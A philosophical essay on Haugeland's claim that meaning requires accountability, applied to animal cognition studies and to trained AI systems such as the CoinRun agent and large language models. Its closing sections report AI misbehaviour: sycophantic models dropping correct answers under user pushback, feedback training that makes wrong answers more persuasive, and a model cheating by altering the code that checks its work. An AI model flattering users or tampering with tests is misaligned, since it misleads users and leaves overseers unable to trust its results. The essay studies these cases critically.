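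This lets the farmer count as thinking about the sun, but it weakens the requirement. If he can think about the sun without being prepared to give up his whole picture of it, then not every thinker has to be prepared to do that. The remaining requirement is something like the farmer's readiness to correct himself about the field. That is much easier to meet, and we can't assume that every animal fails to meet it.

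### Whether commitment presupposes what it explains

The walker who realizes that what she took for a deer is a cow is committed to the standard that deer don't turn into cows. It seems she must be able to think about deer to have this commitment. If thinking about deer also requires the commitment, neither the ability nor the commitment can come first.

Hutto and Satne found a similar circularity in social accounts of content, which Danón illustrates with soccer. To join a game, I must already recognise the ball, see that the others intend to play, and intend to play myself. Haugeland's 1990 account was one of those Hutto and Satne criticised. His later account doesn't derive content from practices in the same way, but the version of the circularity objection about deer can be raised against it.

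He can accept the circle if he is only saying what thought consists in. Chess and its pieces depend on each other in the same way, and children learn both together. Kiesselbach (2012), in *Constructing Commitment*, defends Robert Brandom against a similar charge. Brandom explains what people are committed to by how they treat one another in practice. Critics object that if he describes this treatment in purely non-normative terms, it won't determine what anyone is committed to, and if he uses normative terms, he assumes what he set out to explain. Kiesselbach replies that normative terms need not make the account viciously circular. This may be right about explaining what commitment is, but we still want to know how a child could acquire it without already having it.

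Hannah Ginsborg's idea of "primitive normativity" suggests an answer. *Animal Normativity* (Danón, 2019) illustrates it with a small child who learns from an adult to put green objects in one pile and blue objects in another. The child has no colour concepts, so she can't be following the rule "put the blue things here". But she feels that each object fits in its pile, and she would probably be upset to find one in the wrong place. She is aware that her sorting is appropriate without knowing any rule that makes it so.

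If commitment can begin this way, a child can care that a standard has been broken without first thinking about the standard. But Ginsborg credits the child with thoughts such as "this fits", and such a thought is already about the object in the child's hand. To escape the circle entirely, Haugeland would need to start with something less than a thought, such as a feeling that something is wrong, which goes away when the child moves the object.

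I think he should accept this, but it weakens the contrast between people and other animals. A feeling that goes away when things are put right is close to the tension that Kiverstein and Rietveld attribute to a weaver bird building its nest. If human commitment grows out of such feelings, then accountability comes in degrees, and some animals may have a little of it.

### Whether accountability is only about blame

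Toribio distinguishes being wrong from being answerable for it, which suggests that Haugeland has conflated the two. Perhaps a creature must be accountable before anyone can criticise it for an error, but not before it can make one. For example, Mrs. Griffiths was mistaken when she took her granddaughter for a wild animal, though her dementia excused her.

Haugeland could answer that Mrs. Griffiths had spent a lifetime holding herself to the difference between babies and wild animals, and that this standard still applied to her thoughts when she was ill. So her case doesn't show that a creature could be wrong without ever having held itself to a standard.

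A better example is an error that nobody commits to. Someone who knows how an Ames room works will still see one of the people in it as tiny. She doesn't believe what she sees or act on it, and being conscientious won't make the illusion go away, but what she sees is still inaccurate. A monkey whose visual system estimated size in the same way would presumably see the same thing, and it would be odd to call the woman's perception an inaccurate view of a person but the monkey's only a response.

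The best reply is that the room looks wrong to her only because she can check it against other findings. If she walked up to the apparently tiny person, she would find that he was as tall as she was, and she would know that people don't grow as she approaches them. Haugeland would say that the monkey has no such standard.

That explains how she discovers that she misperceived the person, but not why there would have been no misperception until she discovered it. The person was 1.8 metres tall all along. Haugeland can still ask why the visual state was about the person's height and not just the angle he took up on the retina, and Burge's opponents may doubt that constancy is enough to explain this. But if something other than commitment does explain it, the state can be inaccurate without commitment. This seems to me the most serious of the three objections, because it holds even if Haugeland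 is right about everything he says about responsibility.

### Correction aimed at the deviation

If accountability comes in degrees, we need some idea of what the lower degrees look like. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, argues that there are norms in nature that no person imposes. He proposes that a pattern reflects a norm when something corrects or removes exceptions *because* they are exceptions, and when this helps explain why the pattern lasts. This test would let us recognise a standard without first finding someone who believes in it.

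Bauer's example is a gardener called Larry, whose daffodils grow in rows. Squirrels move the bulbs, and Larry pulls up whatever grows out of line. He may never have thought about the rows, and may be surprised when a neighbour points them out, but his garden still has a standard. The example also helps with the circularity objection, because a person can enforce a standard without thinking about it.

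A norm can exist before anyone has broken it. If every reporter at a press conference wears a pass, and a guard is ready to stop anyone who doesn't, wearing a pass is a norm. But if the reporters had their passes tattooed on their foreheads, the guard would play no part in maintaining the pattern, and it would not be a norm.

Bauer also describes three patterns that look like norms but aren't, which he calls "ersatz" norms. In the first, the rain in Seattle rusts cars so quickly that few last more than ten years. The rain removes old cars, but not because they are old, since it falls on new ones as well. In the second, an ant usually turns 90 degrees before foraging. When it forgets, some accident puts it back on course, such as a gust of wind one day and a falling leaf the next, but nothing ensures that this will happen the next time. In the third, a man still lays his coat over puddles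 for women to walk on. People once criticised men who didn't, but nobody does now, so the norm has lapsed even though he still follows the custom.

Natural selection does better on this test than one might expect. Some dangers, such as infection, kill careful and careless birds alike, but the poison in a butterfly harms only the birds that eat it. Over many generations, selection therefore acts against birds because they eat poisonous butterflies. Bauer does think selection can establish genuine norms.

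His test can also give a different result from Millikan's theory. Suppose the last poisonous butterfly died a few thousand years ago and nothing now removes birds with faulty detectors. By Bauer's reasoning, the norm has lapsed, like the one about coats. Millikan would still determine the detectors' function from the history that explains why the birds have them, at least until later selection, or its absence, gave her reason to say the function was gone.

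Bauer asks whether an animal responds to its own failures, which is closer to Haugeland's concern. He takes from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll the example of a night moth that flees from bats and also from the squeak of a glass stopper. It flees from the stopper every time, however often this proves pointless. Bauer contrasts it with an imagined moth that is sensitive to its mistakes, because it learns to ignore stoppers but still flees from bats.

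Even the second moth may be learning only that fleeing from stoppers wastes energy. A thermostat easily passes the basic test too, since it turns on the furnace because the room's temperature differs from the dial setting. Targeted correction is therefore not enough for accountability. We should also require that the creature do the correcting itself, and that it do so because its findings don't match the object, whether or not the mismatch has harmed it. The commuter who reads the timetable after catching his train meets this condition. He can meet it without being ready to give up his whole framework, so it demands much less than commitment in Haugeland's full sense.

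### An explanation in terms of the brain

Some philosophers hope to find the beginnings of commitment in how brains process information. They suggest that the standards determining what a creature can represent reflect the statistics of the environments where its sensory systems evolved and developed.

A standard example from neuroscience shows how this might work. Suppose a person looks at a block while holding it. Her eyes indicate that it is 10 centimetres wide and her fingers that it is 13. If the estimate from touch has twice the variance of the one from sight, the best way to combine them gives sight twice the weight:

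combined width = (2 × 10 + 1 × 13) ÷ 3 = 11 centimetres

This makes sense only if both signals come from the same block and a block has one width at a time. If her fingers indicated 40 centimetres, it would be better to conclude that she was touching something else. A brain that works like this treats some combinations of signals as impossible for a single object to produce, much as Haugeland's walker does with her findings about the deer.

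The obvious objection is that this uses "commitment" in a different sense. If a person wears distorting glasses for long enough, her senses adjust to each other, but the adjustment involves no refusal to tolerate the discrepancy and no inquiry into what went wrong. Defenders of the neural account reply by distinguishing such processes from florid, self-conscious representing, in which people think about their representations as representations. They claim only that the brain's statistical tuning makes commitment possible, not that it is commitment.

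On this modest reading, the account is plausible and Haugeland can accept much of it. It describes how a creature might detect a conflict, but not what the creature then does about it. Still, the account makes part of his view harder to defend, because if animals' brains also check signals against one another, animals may already have much of what accountability requires. Whether they use it would then be a question for experiments.

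### What animals do when they are unsure

Danón thinks that some animals must have states with content because they respond to the same thing in different ways. Scrub jays store both perishable and lasting food. They have to learn which kinds go off, keep track of how long ago they hid each item, and update what they know when conditions change. A jay with a fixed response to stored worms should respond the same way whenever it comes across the hiding place. This is a reasonable argument that the bird has information about the worm. But all of this behaviour helps the jay to eat, so it doesn't show that the jay cares about anything beyond success.

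Psychologists have come closer to accountability with tests that let an animal decline to answer. In 1995, J. David Smith and colleagues reported on a dolphin called Natua, who had to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for a lower tone, from 1,200 to 2,099 hertz. A third response let him skip the trial and get an easy tone. He used it mostly for tones just below 2,100 hertz, which he found hard to classify, and he often hesitated and wavered between the paddles.

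Natua could have learned to skip hard trials from rewards alone, without knowing that he was unsure. Suppose a correct answer brings 10 units of reward, a wrong one nothing, and skipping 6. For a tone that he classifies correctly 95 per cent of the time, answering has brought 9.5 units on average. For a tone he gets right half the time, it has brought 5. If he just does whatever has brought the most reward for a given sound, he will answer easy trials and skip hard ones without monitoring anything about himself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* makes the general point that very different processes can cause similar behaviour, and gives toy robotic dogs as an example.

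Robert Hampton's experiment with two rhesus monkeys, published in 2001, made this explanation harder to apply. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, had to find it among four pictures. On two thirds of the trials, before the four pictures appeared, the monkey could choose whether to take the test. If it took the test and was right, it got a peanut. If it was wrong, it got nothing, and if it declined, it got an ordinary food pellet, which it liked less than a peanut. On the remaining trials, it had to take the test.

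The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take, which suggests that they declined tests when they had forgotten. They were also more likely to decline on trials where Hampton showed no picture at the start. One monkey met all his criteria for knowing when it remembered, and the other met all but one. No sound or picture present at the moment of choice indicated whether to decline, so the monkeys were apparently using something about their own memory.

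A critic can say that the monkey has learned to decline when its memory is faint or absent, just as it might learn to decline when a light is red. It would then be responding to the state of its memory without taking it to be a memory of anything. In 2006, Smith and colleagues tried to weaken such explanations by delaying feedback. Monkeys classified patterns of dots as sparse or dense, and they got their rewards and penalties only after every four trials, with the rewards first, so they couldn't easily tell which answer had earned what. One of two monkeys still skipped the trials it found hard. But in 2012 Mike Le Pelley showed that a simple model of learning from reward could reproduce the main results of a later experiment of this kind.

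Haugeland's argument doesn't depend on how this dispute ends, because even if Natua and the monkeys know when they are unsure, that doesn't make them accountable. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* quotes Haugeland's description of constitutive skills as "monitoring" skills, whose task is "to watch out for incompatibilities among these results". An animal that declines a test does so because it has too little evidence, not because it has found that two pieces of evidence can't both be right.

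### What animals do when the evidence conflicts

In a 2025 study in *Science*, Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues came closer to testing this. Chimpanzees looking for food chose a box after getting evidence about one of them, such as a rattle when someone shook it. They then got evidence that favoured another box, such as a view of food inside, and could choose again. They tended to switch when the new evidence was stronger and to keep their choice when it was weaker. They also took it into account when the researchers undermined some of the evidence, for instance by revealing that a stone had made the noise. The researchers conclude that chimpanzees weigh conflicting evidence reflectively.

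The result is impressive, and the stone is the most interesting part. A chimpanzee that discounts a rattle because a stone caused it is doing something like what the naturalist does when he asks whether a butterfly caused the bird's illness. The chimpanzee has also learned about the noise without losing any food.

But a chimpanzee can choose the better box without noticing a conflict. If each box might hold food, the rattle and the sight of food can both be good evidence, and the chimpanzee may just be picking the box more likely to hold food. The two conflict only if it believes there is just one piece of food, which can't be in both boxes.

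A test with an opt-out could separate these possibilities. Suppose one nut is equally likely to be in box A, B or C. A rattle from A makes A three times as likely as either of the others, so the chance that the nut is there is 60 per cent. The chimpanzee then glimpses what looks like the nut in B, which multiplies the odds for B by 50. The odds for A, B and C are now 3 to 50 to 1, so the chance for A has fallen to about 6 per cent, although nothing has happened to A itself. If we take B away and offer the animal either A or a small piece of fruit, it should still want A if it treats the findings as separate bets, but take the fruit if it sees that they conflict.

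Danón's later paper adds a case in which the animals have little to gain. Adult female chimpanzees reportedly protest when an adult attacks an infant, even if they aren't involved, and others sometimes step in. Danón suggests that they may feel that the attack is inappropriate without having a general rule in mind. She contrasts this with "robust ought-thoughts", which represent how things should be when they aren't that way now, and require the ability to think beyond the present situation. Either would show that an animal can object to a deviation that doesn't hurt it. But the standard governs conduct within a group, as standards for greeting do, and Haugeland denied that such standards could make anyone wrong about an object.

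### The result that would embarrass Haugeland

Nobody rewarded the babies who banged and dropped toys for doing so, which suggests a better experiment. Suppose an ape that has eaten as much as it wants watches someone put two nuts in a box, then opens the box and finds only one. Does it look for the other nut, or examine the box? If it finds a false bottom, does it lose interest, as the babies did when they saw the opening in the wall? If nuts keep disappearing from boxes of this kind and it never finds out how, does it stop expecting these boxes to keep their contents, while still relying on ordinary ones?

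An ape that did all this would hold on to a standard when something violated it, try to find out what had gone wrong, and give the standard up only when nothing else worked. It would be doing, on a very small scale, what Haugeland asks of a scientist.

| Result | Haugeland | Millikan and Burge | Hutto and Myin | Dennett |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin skips hard tones | skill at earning rewards | it could mishear tones anyway | finer directedness, nothing true or false | "unsure" is apt if it predicts well |
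| Monkey declines when it has forgotten | uses its memory, but checks no findings against others | it monitors a state that was already about the picture | harder to explain without content | a richer pattern of belief |
| Chimpanzee discounts a rattle made by a stone | a possible start on accountability | ordinary error, unusually well corrected | pressure to allow content without language | good reason to speak of evidence |
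| Fed ape investigates a missing nut and finally gives up the standard | real accountability in an animal | welcome, but not needed for aboutness | serious trouble for tying content to social practices | no deeper fact required |

The test results matter least to Millikan and Burge, who think an animal can be wrong whether or not it ever notices. On their view, a wolf could still mistake a cow for a deer even if every animal failed every test in the table. Dennett can adjust what he attributes to an animal as the results come in. The results could threaten Hutto and Myin's view more, since they think truth and falsity depend on practices that animals don't have.

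Haugeland could try to explain away the ape's behaviour as curiosity, a drive that selection favoured because it is usually useful, but the same is probably true of the curiosity that kept astronomers working on Mercury. He could also insist on language or a shared practice, but his argument from the butterflies depends on neither. His most consistent response would be to accept that the ape has accountability. He could then keep his account of accountability and give up only his claim about who has it, since he concluded that animals have only ersatz intentionality by thinking about a bird too simple to ask whether anything had gone wrong.

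## What the positions imply for trained AI systems

When Haugeland compared computers with birds, he was thinking of programs whose symbols got their meaning from programmers. Someone writing a chess program in the 1980s decided which number in its memory would stand for a bishop, and wrote the rules for using that number. Nobody makes such decisions for a neural network. Its developers choose a task and a way of scoring attempts at it, and start with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, set more or less at random. After the network makes an attempt, an algorithm makes small changes to the weights that would have improved the score. After enough repetitions, the network has internal states that nobody designed and that its developers often can't interpret.

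These states have a history that looks much like natural selection. A weight has its present value because similar values led to better scores, much as hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood. Evolution copies whatever survives from a pool of random variations, while a training algorithm calculates how to improve a single network. But Millikan's theory covers learning as well as inheritance, as in her example of a rat that learns to avoid soap, so a network doesn't need ancestors to have functions.

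Dog breeding suggests that any functions the network has are its own, even though the developers chose the score. Pointers freeze when they smell a partridge because hunters bred from dogs that did this. The hunters chose what to reward, but they couldn't have made the smell mean "rabbit" to the dogs just by deciding that it did. Developers are in a similar position, and they can be mistaken about what their training has produced.

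### An agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well trained systems cope with new levels. The player starts at the far left, dodges obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network on levels where the coin was always against the right-hand wall, then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random place. The network still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

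The coin corresponds to the poison in Haugeland's butterfly example, and the end of the level corresponds to the colour yellow. One difference is that a few yellow butterflies were harmless, while in training the end of the level always had a coin.

The researchers also separately examined the "actor", which chooses the moves, and the "critic", which estimates how much reward is coming. The training algorithm uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times that it got there, leaving the spot that the critic rated highest. This seems to count against interpreting the critic's estimates as a sign that the agent was trying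 to reach the wall.

Later work confirmed the main result and found ways to prevent it. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with similar training got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. A coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, so an agent can get it without seeking it, and the extra 3.63 points may come only from greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues had already found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

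The table gives each position's most natural account of the state that drives the agent to the right.

| Position | What the state is about | When the agent runs past a moved coin |
|---|---|---|
| Haugeland | nothing | it misses a reward but makes no mistake |
| Millikan | the coin | it is wrong about where the coin is |
| Neander | the visible features that trigger the state | it is right if those features are present |
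| Dennett | whatever goal best predicts what it does | it is right, since it gets where it was going |
| Searle | nothing, apart from what people take it to be about | it is wrong only by our standards |
| Hutto and Myin | the coin, but without truth or falsity | it misses its target |
| Burge | nothing, unless the system has something like size constancy | it is wrong only if it misperceives the scene |

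Millikan's answer may look strange, since moving the coin barely changes what the agent does. Her reason would be that the training program rewarded contact with the coin, not the wall. In a training level without the coin, reaching the wall would have earned nothing. So the coin explains why running right became a habit. The kimu, whose enjoyment of red things kept them away from predators they couldn't recognise, raised the same worry, and Papineau's reply applies here too. The agent uses this state for only one thing, which leaves plenty of room to argue about what it means.

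Dennett would approve of how Langosco and colleagues decide whether a system has a goal. They compare how probable a run would be if the system were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if the system had none. If the first is higher on average and the reward is low, they say the goal has misgeneralized. In a small grid world, they gave a system that headed for the goal's old position a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, and gave one that had memorised a single route and moved at random elsewhere a probability of about 0.07.

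We can use the same reasoning to ask which goal the CoinRun agent had:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the run if it seeks the right-hand side ÷ probability of the run if it seeks the coin)

During training, the two goals lead to the same runs, so the fraction is 1 and even a million runs don't change the odds. Suppose the agent then passes a coin in the middle of a test level. If we think an agent that wants the right-hand side would do this 90 per cent of the time, and an agent that wants coins 5 per cent of the time, this one run multiplies the odds in favour of the right-hand side by 18.

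Dennett's view allows that there was a fact about what the agent was after even before the test. He denied that the tribe's word "glug" had a definite meaning partly because the tribe had no disposition either way about applying it to gases they hadn't met. The trained agent, by contrast, already had a disposition to run past a moved coin before anyone tested it.

Haugeland would point out that the agent could have noticed that something was wrong. It reached the end of the level, where there had always been a coin, and found none. An 11-month-old might well have investigated. The agent couldn't even learn from a missed reward, as a bird learns from illness, because the researchers had stopped adjusting its weights. The *CoinRun* follow-up describes another agent, ACE, that kept learning on the test levels although it got no information about rewards there. It would go back for a coin in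 situations where the standard agent got stuck. Reward alone can't explain this change in behaviour. Haugeland would still ask whether ACE treated the coin's new position as a problem, or whether its programmers had foreseen the problem and built in a solution.

### Whether training can connect a language model to the world

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of a text, in a stage called pre-training that is usually the longest. The model converts words and parts of words, known as tokens, into lists of numbers called vectors, and uses these to calculate how probable each possible next token is. If a text begins "The capital of France is", training makes "Paris" more probable. We can ask whether anything in the model is about the city or only about the word.

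Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) call this *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They distinguish several senses in which a model's states are called "grounded". Relational grounding connects words to other words, sensorimotor grounding connects them to images and movements, and referential grounding, the only kind that would solve the problem, connects them to the things they are about. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) also focuses mainly on the difference between referential and relational grounding.

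Adding cameras doesn't automatically help. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that learns from recordings of what people see, hear and do, and predicts how the recordings continue. It would connect the word "apple" with the look of apples and the movements of picking one up, but its task would still be to predict the next piece of data. A matching structure also doesn't make one thing represent another, as with the cracks in the dry pond. GPT-3, an early language model, could use a few examples to match new colour words to the numerical codes that computers use for colours. This shows that its vectors for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves, but that alone doesn't make the vectors represent colours.

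They think a state needs a suitable causal connection to what it is about, and a history that gives it a function involving that thing. The first requirement seems easy to meet. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. Language models also learn from what people have written, so the causal chain from uranium to physicists to newspaper readers can extend to the models.

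The second requirement is harder to meet, because the obvious function of a language model is to predict tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore turn to a later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model produces several answers to a question, and people rank them by standards that usually include truthfulness. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers are predicted to rank higher. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that this training can give a model the function of producing true answers, because the truth of an answer depends on the world. A model with that function misrepresents when it produces a false answer, because it fails to do what it is supposed to do.

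They accept the odd consequence that a model that only learned to pair images with captions might have no states about the world, while one that had only ever processed text did. Putting a language model in a robot doesn't necessarily give it such states either. In the SayCan project, a language model split requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot, but nobody adjusted the model according to whether the robot succeeded, so its states didn't have the function of representing apples correctly.

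The trouble with this argument is that people reward answers they *think* are true. If they approve a plain true answer 70 per cent of the time and a polished false one 80 per cent of the time, training will favour the false one. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found something like this in 2024. After training on human feedback, a model got no better at hard questions about long passages, but the people checking its answers accepted wrong ones about 24 per cent more often.

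In CoinRun, the reward depended on the coin itself, but here it depends on approval, and truth matters only as far as it affects approval. Millikan's reasoning about the coin therefore suggests that the model's function is to say what people will approve of. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a system can have a function it often fails to perform, but that doesn't tell us which function this model has.

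Their case is stronger for training in which a program, rather than a rater, checks the answers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model, R1-Zero, that learned to solve mathematics and programming problems from rewards for correct final answers. At least in these subjects, correctness seems to play the same part as the coin in CoinRun, although a programming test can also pass a program that doesn't work.

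Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that a model might acquire short-lived functions from the examples in a prompt, and that pre-training alone might be enough in a domain with strict rules. The network Othello-GPT learned only from lists of moves in the board game Othello. To predict the next move well, it had to keep track of where the pieces were, and researchers found evidence that it had developed an internal representation of the board.

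Cojocariu (2026) raises a more general objection in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, asking whether any list of conditions could solve the problem. He thinks grounding is an organism's "concern-laden encounter with the world", and that describing such an encounter only produces more language. But this doesn't seem to show that a list of conditions must fail. A description of digestion doesn't digest anything, but it can be true, and we can use it to tell whether something is digesting. Cojocariu's emphasis on concern is more promising, and close to what Haugeland thought computers lacked.

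### Whether the words can mean something if the model doesn't

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks Coelho Mollo and Millière look for meaning in the wrong place. He doubts that a model's internal states have functions involving the world, because a model trained on a large body of text in an invented language whose words referred to nothing would probably predict that text just as well. He also finds it odd that a relatively minor stage of training should determine whether a model has intentionality, since models such as GPT-3 wrote impressive text without that stage.

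The second point is weaker than the first. A small event can change what something is for, as when the franchise holder in Panama chose the coin detector because it accepts balboas. Training by reward is also a much larger part of model development than it was in GPT-3's time.

Grindrod proposes asking about the model's words instead. On Millikan's theory, a word or grammatical form survives because using it benefits both speakers and hearers. Statements, for example, persist because they often give hearers true beliefs. Each use of a word gets its meaning from this history, whatever the speaker has in mind. If an ant crawling over sand happens to trace the word "Rome", the marks mean nothing, because the word's history plays no part in explaining them. But a language model produces "Rome" where it does because it has learned from an enormous record of how people use the word.

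Grindrod draws a similar conclusion from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who distinguished between the producers and consumers of a name. The producers of "Aristotle" were people who met Aristotle and could add to what others knew about him. We are consumers, because we rely on information that came from them, but we still use the name to talk about Aristotle. Grindrod thinks language models are consumers of every name they use, whereas people have met the bearers of at least some of the names they use.

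Haugeland could accept most of this, because the automated encyclopedia's sentences also have meaning without expressing anyone's beliefs. Grindrod goes further and thinks a model can itself use words meaningfully, much as an ordinary speaker does. But if the meaning comes entirely from the words' history, it doesn't give the model anything to be right or wrong about.

### The argument that the words mean nothing either

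Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window and says "A bat is stuck in the window". She thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most of us would say that her statement is false, although her listeners would find it true if they took her to mean a cricket bat. Her intention seems to determine what she said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, because any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, and something has to determine which one the speaker is using.

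They don't require Sita to think about conventions or communication. It is enough that her concept of the flying animal explains why she says "bat". But they argue that a language model has no such concept, partly because it encodes "bat" in the same vector whichever kind of bat is meant.

This is true only of the model's first step. Grindrod explains that the transformer, the design behind current language models, mainly serves to replace that first vector with new ones that depend on the surrounding words. If someone asks which mammals can fly, the vectors that lead the model to answer "bat" will differ from those in a conversation about cricket. This removes one reason for denying that the model has a concept of bats, though it doesn't prove that the model has one.

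Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar and word patterns as English but completely different meanings. A model trained on that community's texts would end up with the same weights as a model trained on English texts, and would give the same outputs. They conclude that meaning makes no difference to what models produce.

A defender of teleosemantics can accept that the two models would be the same inside and compare them to the coin detectors built for quarters and for balboas. If meaning depends on history, the same words can mean different things in two identical models with different histories. The argument does show that nobody could tell what a model's words meant by examining only the model. That would disturb anyone who, like Haugeland, thinks meaning has to be available from the speaker's own side.

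Other philosophers deny that speakers need such intentions. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen describe Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel actually proved. She knows nothing else about Peano, but when she repeats the claim, she still says something false about him, because she got the name from people who used it for him. Perhaps models get the names they use in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as the website did. In Kripke's example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor when he uses it for the aardvark.

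Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a language model to a photocopier, which produces meaningful copies without intending anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree about photocopiers, but point out that a copy inherits its meaning from an original that somebody wrote, whereas a language model's new sentence has no original. This is a good objection to the comparison, but it may not be enough for their argument. People understand a new sentence from the meanings of its words and how they fit together, and a model could inherit those without copying a whole sentence.

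Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model's outputs seem meaningful because we pretend that a competent speaker produced them, and they call this kind of meaning "ersatz". Their use of the word goes further than Haugeland's, because they deny that a model's sentences have even derived meaning.

### Whether random sampling rules out choice

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, comes closer to Haugeland's concern with responsibility. He argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments, and that such an agent must have intentionality of its own and treat its actions as its own. He compares a language model to a thermometer. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a cold room has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake. Haugeland said much the same about the healthy bird, but he was asking what it takes to be wrong about a butterfly, while Keshet is asking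 what it takes to deserve blame.

The title refers to how a model produces text. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, then normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature (T) can make the differences between the probabilities larger or smaller. The model raises each probability to the power of 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the probabilities are 0.8 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no". At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "yes" becomes 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. At a temperature of 2, it is about 0.67.

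Keshet is right that picking at random isn't choosing. If a judge reached verdicts by rolling dice, we wouldn't say she had weighed the evidence. But he also discusses a setting in which the model always picks the most probable token, and he doesn't think this would make it an agent. So by his own account, randomness can't be what keeps the model from being an agent. If a model did weigh reasons, it would do so when calculating a probability of 0.8 for "yes", before sampling.

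Keshet also says that sampling plays no part in training. That is true of pre-training, but in training from human feedback, a model generates answers and an algorithm changes the model according to how well those answers score. This doesn't make the answers commitments, but it does mean we can't describe such a model simply as a record of which words tend to follow which. It also means we need evidence about whether the model ever does what Keshet says it can't, such as taking back an answer because the answer was wrong.

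### Reckoning and judgment

*The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, is the fullest extension of Haugeland's view to AI. Smith distinguishes "reckoning", the skilled calculation at which computers excel, from "judgment", which requires a thinker to be committed to the world and to take responsibility for getting it right.

Smith gives more credit to neural networks than Haugeland gave to the programs of his day. Early researchers assumed that the world comes neatly divided into objects and properties, which they could list and give to a machine as symbols. Smith thinks this was a mistake about the world as well as about the mind. He uses "registration" to mean finding things intelligible in a certain way, as when a farmer, a geologist and a painter find different things in one hillside. Neural networks do better partly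 because they start from large amounts of fine detail and don't need anyone to divide up the world first.

But any registration leaves something out or gets something wrong. Smith therefore thinks a system with judgment has to know the difference between the world and its own way of registering it, and has to defer to the world when the two conflict. This is Haugeland's commitment applied to everyday things. A hospital program can draw the right conclusions from the record entry "the patient is stable", but a nurse who has just seen the patient turn blue will stop trusting the record.

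Smith's argument is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on Haugeland's claim that a computer can't disobey its highest-priority program. He concluded that no approach researchers had yet proposed, including neural networks, would lead to genuine intelligence. He also worried that people would hand decisions that need judgment to machines that can only reckon. But he wrote before language models could hold a conversation, so his conclusion needs testing against newer systems.

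### Whether current systems answer to more than a score

Conversation is a poor test of understanding, because people have read it into computer programs since the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, note that better conversation might only strengthen this tendency. A more useful test is whether a system corrects itself even when an error has had no bad consequences for it, as accountability requires.

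Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested 14 openly available models. They could often correct an error in a user's message, but when the same error appeared in text presented as their own, they failed to correct it 64.5 per cent of the time on average. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced these failures by 89.3 per cent.

The effect of "Wait" shows that the models mostly had the skill they needed and didn't use it. Haugeland would say they lacked the commitment that makes people look for errors without being told to.

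Models that learn from rewards for correct answers do better at this. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero began to stop mid-solution and re-examine its earlier steps, although nobody had given it examples of this. This looks more like accountability, but checking its work also raised its score, so we can't tell from such cases whether the system would keep checking if doing so no longer raised its score.

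Cases where truth and approval differ are more informative. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the influence of other rewards that had kept flattery in check. That year, *SycEval*, by Aaron Fanous and colleagues, tested how three models responded when a user disputed their answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed a wrong answer to a right one in 43.52 per cent of cases, and a right answer to a wrong one in 14.66 per cent.

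A model that agreed with every objection would also correct many wrong answers, so the first figure is less encouraging than it looks. The second is more informative, because a person who knows the right dose of a drug shouldn't change her mind just because someone tells her she is wrong. But people do this too, especially when their boss objects, and we don't conclude that they were never thinking about the drug. These results suggest that approval influenced the models more than it should have, but they don't show that it was the only influence.

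The gap between a score and a task can be very large. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In a June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR put the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and at over 270 hours if it counts as success. METR didn't regard these figures as robust, but the second is more than 23 times the first for the same behaviour, because only the scoring standard changed.

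A program can cheat on a test, for instance by altering the code that checks its work. It then succeeds by the scoring program's standard but fails by the standard of the people who set the task. Both standards are real, but both come from people, who wrote the scoring program and decided what would count as cheating. The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours measures how far apart the standards are, but doesn't show whether the model holds itself to either of them.

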